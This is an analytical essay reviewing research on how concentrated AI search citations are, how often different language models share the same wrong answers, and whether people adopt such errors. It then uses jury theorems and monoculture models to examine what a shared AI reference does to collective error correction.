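A count of citations doesn't show how much each source influenced an answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and its AI overview named Paul. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. That post probably determined the answer, but an auditor counting citations would have given every source equal credit.

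Even when a cited page fully supports a claim, the model may have learned the answer in training rather than from the page. Matlin and colleagues call this kind of support corroborative attribution.

AI search systems can give similar answers while citing mostly different sites. Li and colleagues compared overviews from Baidu, Google in Chinese, and Google in English for the 331 questions that all three answered. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between the lists. The median was 0.81 between Baidu and Google in Chinese, 0.79 between Google in Chinese and Google in English, and 0.70 between Baidu and Google in English. The Jaccard similarity between the sites they cited, which is the number of sites both cited divided by the number cited by either, was between 0.008 and 0.034.

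The contrast is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Baidu cited 443 sites and Google cited 2,843 in Chinese, so their Jaccard similarity couldn't have exceeded 443/2,843, or 0.16, even if Google had cited every site that Baidu did. They shared 103 sites, nearly a quarter of Baidu's. The similarity scores for answers are also hard to interpret, because two answers about the same disease will use many of the same words even if they recommend different treatments. The program read only about the first 128 tokens of each answer. Li and colleagues warn that they compared sites across whole collections but compared answers question by question, so the two results don't show that any particular pair of similar answers had different sources.

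Grossman and colleagues made a more direct comparison by slightly rewording 200 queries, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's", and measuring how much the sources and the text changed. Larger changes in the sources tended to accompany larger changes in the text, with a correlation of 0.62 for overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. Retrieval therefore seems to affect what these systems write, although some queries may simply produce more variation in both. Two answers could still agree because their sources copied the same original, and no citation audit has traced the cited pages back to their origins.

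### More or less concentrated than ordinary search?

An AI answer usually shows fewer sources than a page of search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias* reports an average of 4.3 links per answer for the six AI systems, compared with 10.3 for Google and Bing. Google's overviews are an exception, with about as many sources as the ranked results below them.

The same comparison found more variety over many queries. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% came only from AI systems, 38% from both kinds of search and 25% only from Google or Bing. But the comparison covered six AI systems and only two search engines, and six systems would probably turn up more unusual sites even if each were as narrow as a search engine. The AI systems also had lower Gini coefficients, but the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT against Google but not Bing. Gemini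 and Grok cited the fewest sources, which tends to lower the coefficient, so these results are weak evidence that AI systems spread their citations more evenly.

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, since they counted overview citations and ordinary links on the same results pages.

| Most common sites | Share of overview citations | Share of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 20.0% | 47.0% |
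| Top 10 | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| Top 50 | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Top 100 | 57.1% | 72.3% |

First-page links were also more concentrated than overview links by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Five sites had 47.0% of first-page links, so the index is at least 0.47²/5 = 0.044, about what it would be if the links were split equally among 23 sites. The published shares for overviews imply an index of at most 0.016, equivalent to an equal split among 60 or more sites.

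Most of this difference comes from social media. The first pages had about 32 links each, far more than the usual ten ranked results, and 49.9% of those links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of overview citations. Because each platform counts as one source, the first pages look very concentrated.

Without the social media platforms, the comparison reverses, and overviews were slightly more concentrated than the results around them. Nearly all the social media links must go to sites in the top 100, because there are only 11 such platforms and the large ones dominate. Subtracting those links leaves the other top sites with (57.1 − 14.2)/(100 − 14.2) = 50% of the remaining overview citations and (72.3 − 49.9)/(100 − 49.9) = 45% of the remaining first-page links.

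News allows another rough comparison, although the queries and dates differ. The ten most cited outlets received 61% of news citations from OpenAI's models in 2025, 21% from Google's and 19% from Perplexity's. In Google's News tab in 2024, the top ten outlets accounted for 21.5% of American results. OpenAI's citations were therefore much more concentrated than conventional news search results, while Google's and Perplexity's were about as concentrated. Baidu's overviews are highly concentrated too, but Li and colleagues didn't measure Baidu's ordinary results, which may favour its own sites just as much.

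AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search in that a typical answer cites fewer sources. Over many queries, Google's overviews are less concentrated than its ordinary search by HHI and by the share of the top sites, but only if each social platform counts as a single source. The difference between AI and ordinary search is not consistent across companies. The audits have found larger gaps between OpenAI and Perplexity, and between Wenxin and DeepSeek, than between AI search as a whole and the search engines it is replacing.

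## Do different models make the same mistakes, and do people pick them up?

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can ask another company's assistant, which will usually cite different sites. The second answer doesn't help much if both assistants make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using models' recorded answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

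| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because questions on HELM have three wrong options, while most on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance, including pairs from different companies. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%.

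Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that different models also produce similar open-ended writing, which has no wrong answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remains, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

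### Newer models

Most studies of newer models report the correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers. This correlation is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports it for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers six leading models that had to pick the better of two answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests 15 open models on whether statements are true, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity.

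| Study | Same company or family | Different companies or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, a harder exam (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Using models from different companies lowered the correlation by at most 0.10, and in one study did not lower it at all. It was still better than asking the same model again, since Liu found a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model. The lowest correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 0.07, was between leading models and weaker open ones, so a less accurate model may be a more independent check.

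Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, the figure falls to 8.2%, but it rises back to 9.5% if the second company's model is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims. In the paper's data, pairing models from different families cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

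Models can fail on the same questions because some questions are hard, even if their wrong answers all differ. Different wrong answers are much less dangerous to someone who checks one assistant against another, because the disagreement is a warning. Liu therefore calculates the chance that *M* models all give the same wrong answer as the chance that all *M* are wrong, multiplied by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer. For four models, *s*^*M* is 0.06 if *s* is 0.5 but 0.66 if *s* is 0.9.

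Liu's four models did not agree on a wrong answer to any of 60 competition mathematics problems. They agreed on a wrong answer to 3.0% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate science test, and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro. These two figures are probably too high for today's assistants, because something in the set-up seems to have lowered the models' accuracy. The four models' most common answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while the best model in Chen's study scored 85%.

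Pairwise correlations also can't show how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair's errors are uncorrelated. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong models on each question is always even, but they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions if that number is always odd. Chen counted joint failures directly and found that 67 models all missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations implied about 2%. On each multiple-choice GPQA question, at least one of 52 models was right, but with that many models, at least one will usually guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model got the same ten wrong.

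Models may share mistakes more often on specialist subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, although at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models were all wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. If the questions were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about half the time, as if guessing, to produce that many shared errors.

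### Why models agree on wrong answers

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the agreement. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will be marked wrong and appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each know 60% of the answers would agree on 36% of the questions where both were marked wrong. Two models that each know 90% would agree on 73%, because they make fewer real errors but face the same number of faulty questions. Wrong keys alone could therefore produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, in which agreement rises with accuracy.

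There is good evidence that tests contain many such faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists to examine 308 apparent errors by leading models on six physics tests. The question or its answer key was at fault in 194 cases and the grading in 95, which left 19 real mistakes. For four of the tests, the physicists examined only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so the share of real mistakes may be higher among other errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that bad questions or labels caused most of the errors on most of the older tests it covers.

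Yet some shared mistakes are real. Liu inspected the roughly six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer, and found that the models had applied a familiar convention where it didn't belong, such as reporting a quantity of heat in the usual textbook unit. Gorbett and colleagues detected shared mistakes without an answer key by giving models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share a mistake. The method gives only a minimum for the number of shared mistakes, because it misses consistent ones, as when both models accept only the false statement.

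Mistaken models also agree more often when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. The chance figure of 33% on HELM assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If 75% of mistaken models chose one option, 15% another and 10% the third, two unconnected models would agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which is what Kim and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to being right and may appeal to models that are more accurate. Someone comparing two assistants would still see the same wrong answer from both, but AI may be responsible for less of the problem, because people might choose that answer without it.

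Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes, using 38 models and ten tests. To allow for wrong options that tempt many models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would agree on a question when both were mistaken, and counted only agreement beyond that. They measured similarity in writing by compressing pairs of the models' answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to the tests. If two answers together compress to little more than the size of one, they share much of their structure. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, but the effect was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. Their baseline also removes any mistake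 that nearly all 38 models make, and these mistakes matter most for a monoculture.

A preference for certain answer letters can produce a similar pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from their overall skill, and that it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for each model's preferences and still finds signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident mistakes. But the comparison covered only 46 science questions, and one result, based on 12 shared errors, wasn't statistically significant.

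Shared ancestry explains some of the most extreme cases of agreement. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two, but they probably weren't developed separately. Models can also inherit mistakes by training on one another's output. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

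Models may make the same mistakes because they learn from the same concentrated sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that models repeat factual errors from their training text, and that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. Shared data is therefore a plausible cause, but none of the correlation studies isolates its effect. Researchers could do so by training models of the same design on two corpora with few sites in common, such as Common Corpus and FineWeb. If shared data is the main cause, these models' errors should be much less correlated than those of two models trained on separate halves of FineWeb.

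### Three models forecast the same events

Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys and tempting wrong options, because events settle the answers and the questions aren't multiple choice. On such questions, Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. But the way Spiro defines error inflates the correlation.

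An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters say 50% every time, both have an error of −0.5 for every event that happens and +0.5 for every event that doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, but this reveals no shared misconception about any event. If each forecaster instead independently picks numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen, the outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors and the random choices add 0.04 to each. The correlation is then 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the three models' errors.

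Forecasters with some skill would have a lower correlation than that. For two well-calibrated forecasters who have nothing in common except the outcomes, the expected correlation is √(*B*₁*B*₂)/*V*, where *B* is the Brier score (the average squared error) and *V* is the variance of the outcomes, which can't exceed 0.25. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, so the formula gives about 0.70 or more. This benchmark is rough because the models were overconfident, which would lower the expected correlation. The models may therefore share more error than the gap between 0.70 and 0.77 suggests. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

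Other results from the study support the idea of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The flaw doesn't affect this result, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average size of the errors.

Spiro then examined whether the models had influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast just before the launch with its forecast from February 2023. Forecasts had tended to move towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that forecasters had moved 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The models it tested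 also didn't exist yet in early 2023, when people were using an earlier version of ChatGPT. The null result is therefore very weak evidence that people resist models' errors.

In the third study, Spiro compared people's biases with models' biases by subject. Before ChatGPT launched, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of technology events by 25.0 points, and the models, when asked about such questions later, overestimated it by 24.9. Across five subjects, the biases of people and models correlated at 0.87. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that models learned existing human biases from their training text, and that the danger is that they will confirm those biases rather than introduce new ones.

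That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it has the same flaw as the first correlation. A bias here is the average forecast minus the average outcome, so if few of the technology events happened, people and models would both seem too optimistic about technology. Shared outcomes could also explain the reversal. Spiro gives one set of model biases for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions came from before ChatGPT, so those biases mostly reflect the same outcomes as the earlier human forecasts rather than the later ones. The reversal could also be due to chance, since there were only five subjects, with 16 technology questions before the launch and 8 after it. In Spiro's own test, the change in correlation was not statistically significant.

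### Do ordinary users adopt the errors?

Experiments that give people a wrong answer from a chatbot provide more direct evidence. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They moved towards the model's guess even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, participants who also saw arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong.

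People seem to detect some errors using what they already know. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) compares how participants treated right and wrong answers from an assistant called Theta. They behaved differently on most measures, possibly because they were drawing on their own knowledge. But they didn't rate Theta's justifications for wrong answers significantly lower, and they were slightly more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong (5.10 against 4.82). The researchers suggest that participants' intuitions about those questions may also have been wrong. If so, people have the most trouble noticing a model's mistake when they were already inclined to make it, which fits Spiro's idea that models confirm existing biases.

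In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was right, but less likely to when it was wrong. When it was wrong, each additional unit of trust cut the odds of a correct final answer by about 31%. Participants who felt familiar with the subject also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they overestimated what they knew.

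Consulting a model can therefore make people more accurate on average and still spread its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would get 60% of questions right alone and a model gets 90% right. People adopt the model's answer 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, and otherwise keep their own. Their overall accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, but on the questions the model gets wrong, it falls from 60% to 30%, and half of the people adopt the same wrong answer.

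Spiro cites some evidence of an overall gain from a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate, as one would expect if a model is usually better informed than the person asking. Today's assistants are much more accurate than those in most of these experiments, so the average benefit has probably grown, but users who rarely encounter mistakes may also stop looking for them.

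Much less is known about whether people's beliefs become more alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on wrong AI advice, with tasks ranging from nutrition to solving a maze. The outcomes it lists are mainly individuals' reliance on the advice and their accuracy, not whether they made the same mistakes. Spiro found no change in the variance of Metaculus forecasts after ChatGPT's launch, but that variance was measured across the community's forecasts on different questions. It would have stayed the same even if forecasters had come to agree with each other on every question.

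The clearest signs of convergence are in how people write. Sourati and colleagues cite research that found that style became less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing as the use of language models spread. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because people can write in the same style and still disagree about the facts. A direct test would randomly assign people to one assistant, to several different assistants or to none, and ask them all the same questions. Researchers would then count how often two people in the same group gave the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did for pairs of models.

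## What does a shared reference do to collective error correction?

A mistake that many people pick up from a shared reference does lasting damage only if nobody corrects it. To correct it, someone has to hold a different belief, notice that it conflicts with the reference, check the matter without relying on that reference, and get the record changed. All four have to happen, so the chance of correction is the product of their probabilities.

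Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader in 10,000 completes all four steps for a given mistake. A page with a million readers then gets about 100 correctors, and a page with 5,000 readers has a 39% chance of getting at least one. If reliance on a shared assistant cuts the rate to one in 100,000, the popular page still gets about ten correctors, but the obscure page's chance falls to 5%. Mistakes on obscure subjects are therefore much more likely to survive. The calculation assumes that readers' chances are independent of each other. If one cause stopped every reader at the same step, the mistake would survive no matter how many people read the page.

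### From a different belief to a changed record

A widely used reference makes competing beliefs less common, as it should when it is correct. But when it is wrong or leaves out a real dispute, fewer people start with a belief that could expose the problem.

A shared reference can make conflicting evidence easier to notice. Nearly every reference work names the Nile as the longest river, so a geographer who gets a new length for the Amazon knows exactly which claim it threatens. If every atlas named a different river, another measurement would surprise nobody. Someone who objects to a printed encyclopaedia can also point to a page that everyone else can open, but language models write a new answer for each user in private, so they lose part of this advantage.

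Checking a shared reference requires evidence that didn't come through it. A second assistant supplies only some of that evidence, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) worries that people may also become less able to check. On Hila's account, people have reflective knowledge of a claim only if they understand the grounds for it or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of their source. Models pass on claims whose grounds other people established. The more reliable the models are, the less reason users have to learn those grounds, so fewer users can recognise a mistake. This argument is philosophical, not empirical, and it is weaker for users who ask a model to explain the grounds.

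Language models may differ most from earlier references in how they are corrected. Any reader can edit most Wikipedia articles, but only the developer can change a model's weights. An outsider can correct a web page and hope that the model retrieves it, or that the next round of training includes it. Even then, the model may also draw on uncorrected copies, including any that AI systems have written in the meantime.

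### Why a crowd of poor judges can beat one good one

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that members are right or wrong independently of one another, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that slightly favours the right answer, and over many tosses that side almost always comes up more often.

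If 101 people answer questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 of them are right on any question, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. A majority needs 51, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If all 101 people adopt the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because the vote now only repeats the model's answer. The group is wrong about five times as often as before.

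The cases in between are less obvious. Each row of the table shows what happens if a set number of people adopt the model's answer and the rest judge for themselves.

| People who defer | Average person right | Majority right when the model is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 61% | 93% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 63% | 81% | 98.0% |
| 17 | 65% | 49% | 94.9% |
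| 30 | 69% | 3% | 90.3% |
| 101 | 90% | 0% | 90.0% |

A little deference to the model also helps the majority. The model is more accurate than any one person, so the group does best to give it several votes. The ideal weight for an independent judge is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 2.20 for the model and 0.41 for each person. The model should therefore get about 5.4 votes, and the majority does best when about five people defer to it. *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) argues that deference to opinion leaders can improve both individuals and groups under certain conditions, and that it need not violate independence.

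But people have no personal reason to stop at five, because each one who defers becomes 30 percentage points more accurate, whatever happens to the vote. The group's accuracy depends on some people not deferring, even though they would be wrong less often if they did.

### How much deference a crowd can overrule

When the model is wrong, everyone who defers to it is wrong as well. If a share *s* of the group defers, the share who are right is on average (1 − *s*)*p*. This exceeds one half only if

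*s* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

For *p* = 0.6, the limit is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth. That is about 17 of 101 people, which is why the majority has about an even chance of being right in that row of the table. The limit is one eleventh if people are right 55% of the time and three eighths if they are right 80% of the time, and it can never exceed one half.

The one-sixth limit matters more in large groups. If 30 of 101 people defer to a mistaken model, the independent members still have a 3% chance of outvoting it by luck. With the same proportion of a million people deferring, that chance is practically zero. But if less than one sixth of a group that large defers, the crowd is nearly certain to overrule the model.

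Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, each voter follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Voters can differ in ability, choose among any number of alternatives and approve more than one. Let Δ*p* be the average voter's chance of approving the right answer minus the chance of approving its strongest rival. A large enough group will find the right answer, however bad the leader is, if π < Δ*p*/(Δ*p* + 1). With two answers and *p* = 0.6, Δ*p* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the limit on π is again 0.2/1.2, or one sixth.

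In this version, it matters whether people's own mistakes agree. Suppose 60% of people know the year of a battle and the other 40% divide evenly among four wrong years, 10% for each. Then Δ*p* is 0.5 and the limit rises to one third. With the same accuracy, the group can overrule twice as much deference because its mistakes are scattered.

Well over one sixth of people use AI assistants, but someone who uses one may not defer to it on a particular question. Nobody has measured how many people would accept the same wrong answer to the same question.

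### Counting independent judges

Researchers often summarise dependence by converting a group into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the effective number is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of judges is *n* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* points out, it can't exceed 1/*r* for any positive *r*, however many judges join. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models with an average correlation of 0.39 and got an effective number of 2.2.

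*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number, *n*_eff, to approximate the majority's accuracy as Φ((*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*_eff)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 101 independent people who are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives 98%.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, relates the correlation between voters to how often they follow an opinion leader. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, then *r* = π², where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader. Voters who follow the leader half the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.25. We can now compare the accuracy estimated by the formula with the accuracy calculated directly from the opinion-leader model, again with everyone right 60% of the time.

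| Chance of following the leader | *r* | People | Effective number | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 101 | 50 | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,001 | 99 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 101 | 3.9 | 66% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10,001 | 4.0 | 66% | 60% |

The estimates are fairly close, but they miss the most important difference between the two levels of deference. At 10%, a large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader, so its accuracy approaches certainty, although the formula caps it at 100 effective votes. At 50%, the crowd repeats the leader's answer almost every time, so it is only as accurate as one person, not the four implied by the formula. A measured correlation is useful for comparing groups, but it can't show on its own whether a group will correct its mistakes. To find that out, a researcher needs to know how many people are also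 wrong on the questions the shared source gets wrong.

### Thinking for yourself about the same evidence

People can make the same mistake without deferring to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes aren't necessarily statistically independent just because the voters didn't influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, the testimony is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

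Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in most courtrooms and many expert panels because their members share the same evidence. His theorem can fail even if we consider only cases with the same evidence, where any remaining differences between jurors could be independent. In some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and a typical juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding jurors then makes the majority more likely to convict an innocent person.

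A weaker theorem avoids the problem by assuming only that the evidence helps people more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "the group cannot beat the facts." Their accuracy rises only towards the probability that the evidence is helpful, plus half the probability that it favours neither side.

This result applies to readers who take an AI answer seriously but weigh it for themselves. Suppose everyone's only evidence is the same AI overview, and on 10% of questions it would lead a typical careful reader to the wrong conclusion. However many careful readers vote, their majority will be right on at most 90% of questions. Advice to think critically about AI answers won't raise that limit unless it also leads some readers to other evidence.

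### When everyone picks the best adviser

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found another way that a better source can make a group worse off. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewer or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

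Their theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one must be better, on average, than its runner-up, so the firm that hires second would gain from a fresh ranking. Second, that firm must do better when its competitor has used a less accurate ranking, since this leaves better candidates to choose from. When both conditions hold, there is an algorithm more accurate than the interviewers that each firm should use, whatever the other does, to get the better hire. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

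A small example using the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the interviewers and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Competitor uses an interviewer | Competitor uses the algorithm |
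|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an interviewer | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and hire people worth 6.18 on average. If both had used their own interviewers, they would have averaged 6.21. The best combined result comes when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm would then do better by adopting it too.

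The loss here is tiny, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit on how large it can get (this Kleinberg is Robert, while Raghavan's co-author is Jon). *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* extends the model to any number of firms and advisers. It shows that when every firm chooses the adviser that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choices would achieve. The guarantee requires that every adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If advisers' systematic bias has no limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a reference that consistently gets certain questions backwards.

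The hiring result doesn't transfer directly to beliefs. Only one firm can hire the best candidate, but any number of people can believe the same true statement about the Nile. Duplicated beliefs mainly disadvantage people who gain by finding what others have missed, such as scientists, investigative journalists and investors.

### Keeping unpopular ideas alive in science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a research community often does better if some of its members pursue the less promising approach. Suppose ten teams each choose one of two methods for solving a problem. With five or more teams working on it, the better method has a 60% chance of success and the worse one has 30%. If all ten teams choose the better method, the field has a 60% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly, and the methods fail independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%.

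Kitcher didn't think this required scientists to be selfless. A scientist who wants to be first may choose a neglected method because fewer rivals are using it. A shared assistant could weaken that incentive by persuading everyone that the neglected method is hopeless, or strengthen it by pointing out which approaches nobody has tried.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed in work published from 2007 onwards that scientists can also share evidence too quickly. In his computer models, each scientist repeatedly tests whichever of two options looks better and learns from colleagues' results. In a closely connected community, a run of unlucky results can persuade everyone to drop the better option, and then nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more often right in the end.

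In a simplified case, an established treatment helps half of patients and a new one helps 55%. Five laboratories each try the new one on 20 patients and give it up if fewer than half recover. If each laboratory sees only its own results, it has a 25% chance of giving up, and all five give up about once in a thousand times. If they pool their results from the start, they have 100 patients and a 13% chance of giving up together. Pooling raises each laboratory's chance of making the right decision from 75% to 87%, but it also makes it over 100 times as likely that nobody will continue with the better treatment.

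Zollman's historical example was the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in the 1950s failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers lost interest until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that having fewer connections only helps in difficult cases, where the options are nearly equal, data is scarce and there are few researchers. For easier questions, the community should share everything. Zollman wanted dissent to last only long enough for the evidence to accumulate, since a field that never agrees can't use what it has learned.

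### Does it count if people who share a source agree?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that it can be a mistake to trust a claim more because many people believe it. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and its answer is that a claim is true. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds in its favour are now 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A neighbour who would repeat any answer the model gave her then agrees. The odds stay at 9 to 1, even if a thousand more neighbours like her agree, because they would all have agreed just as readily if the model were wrong.

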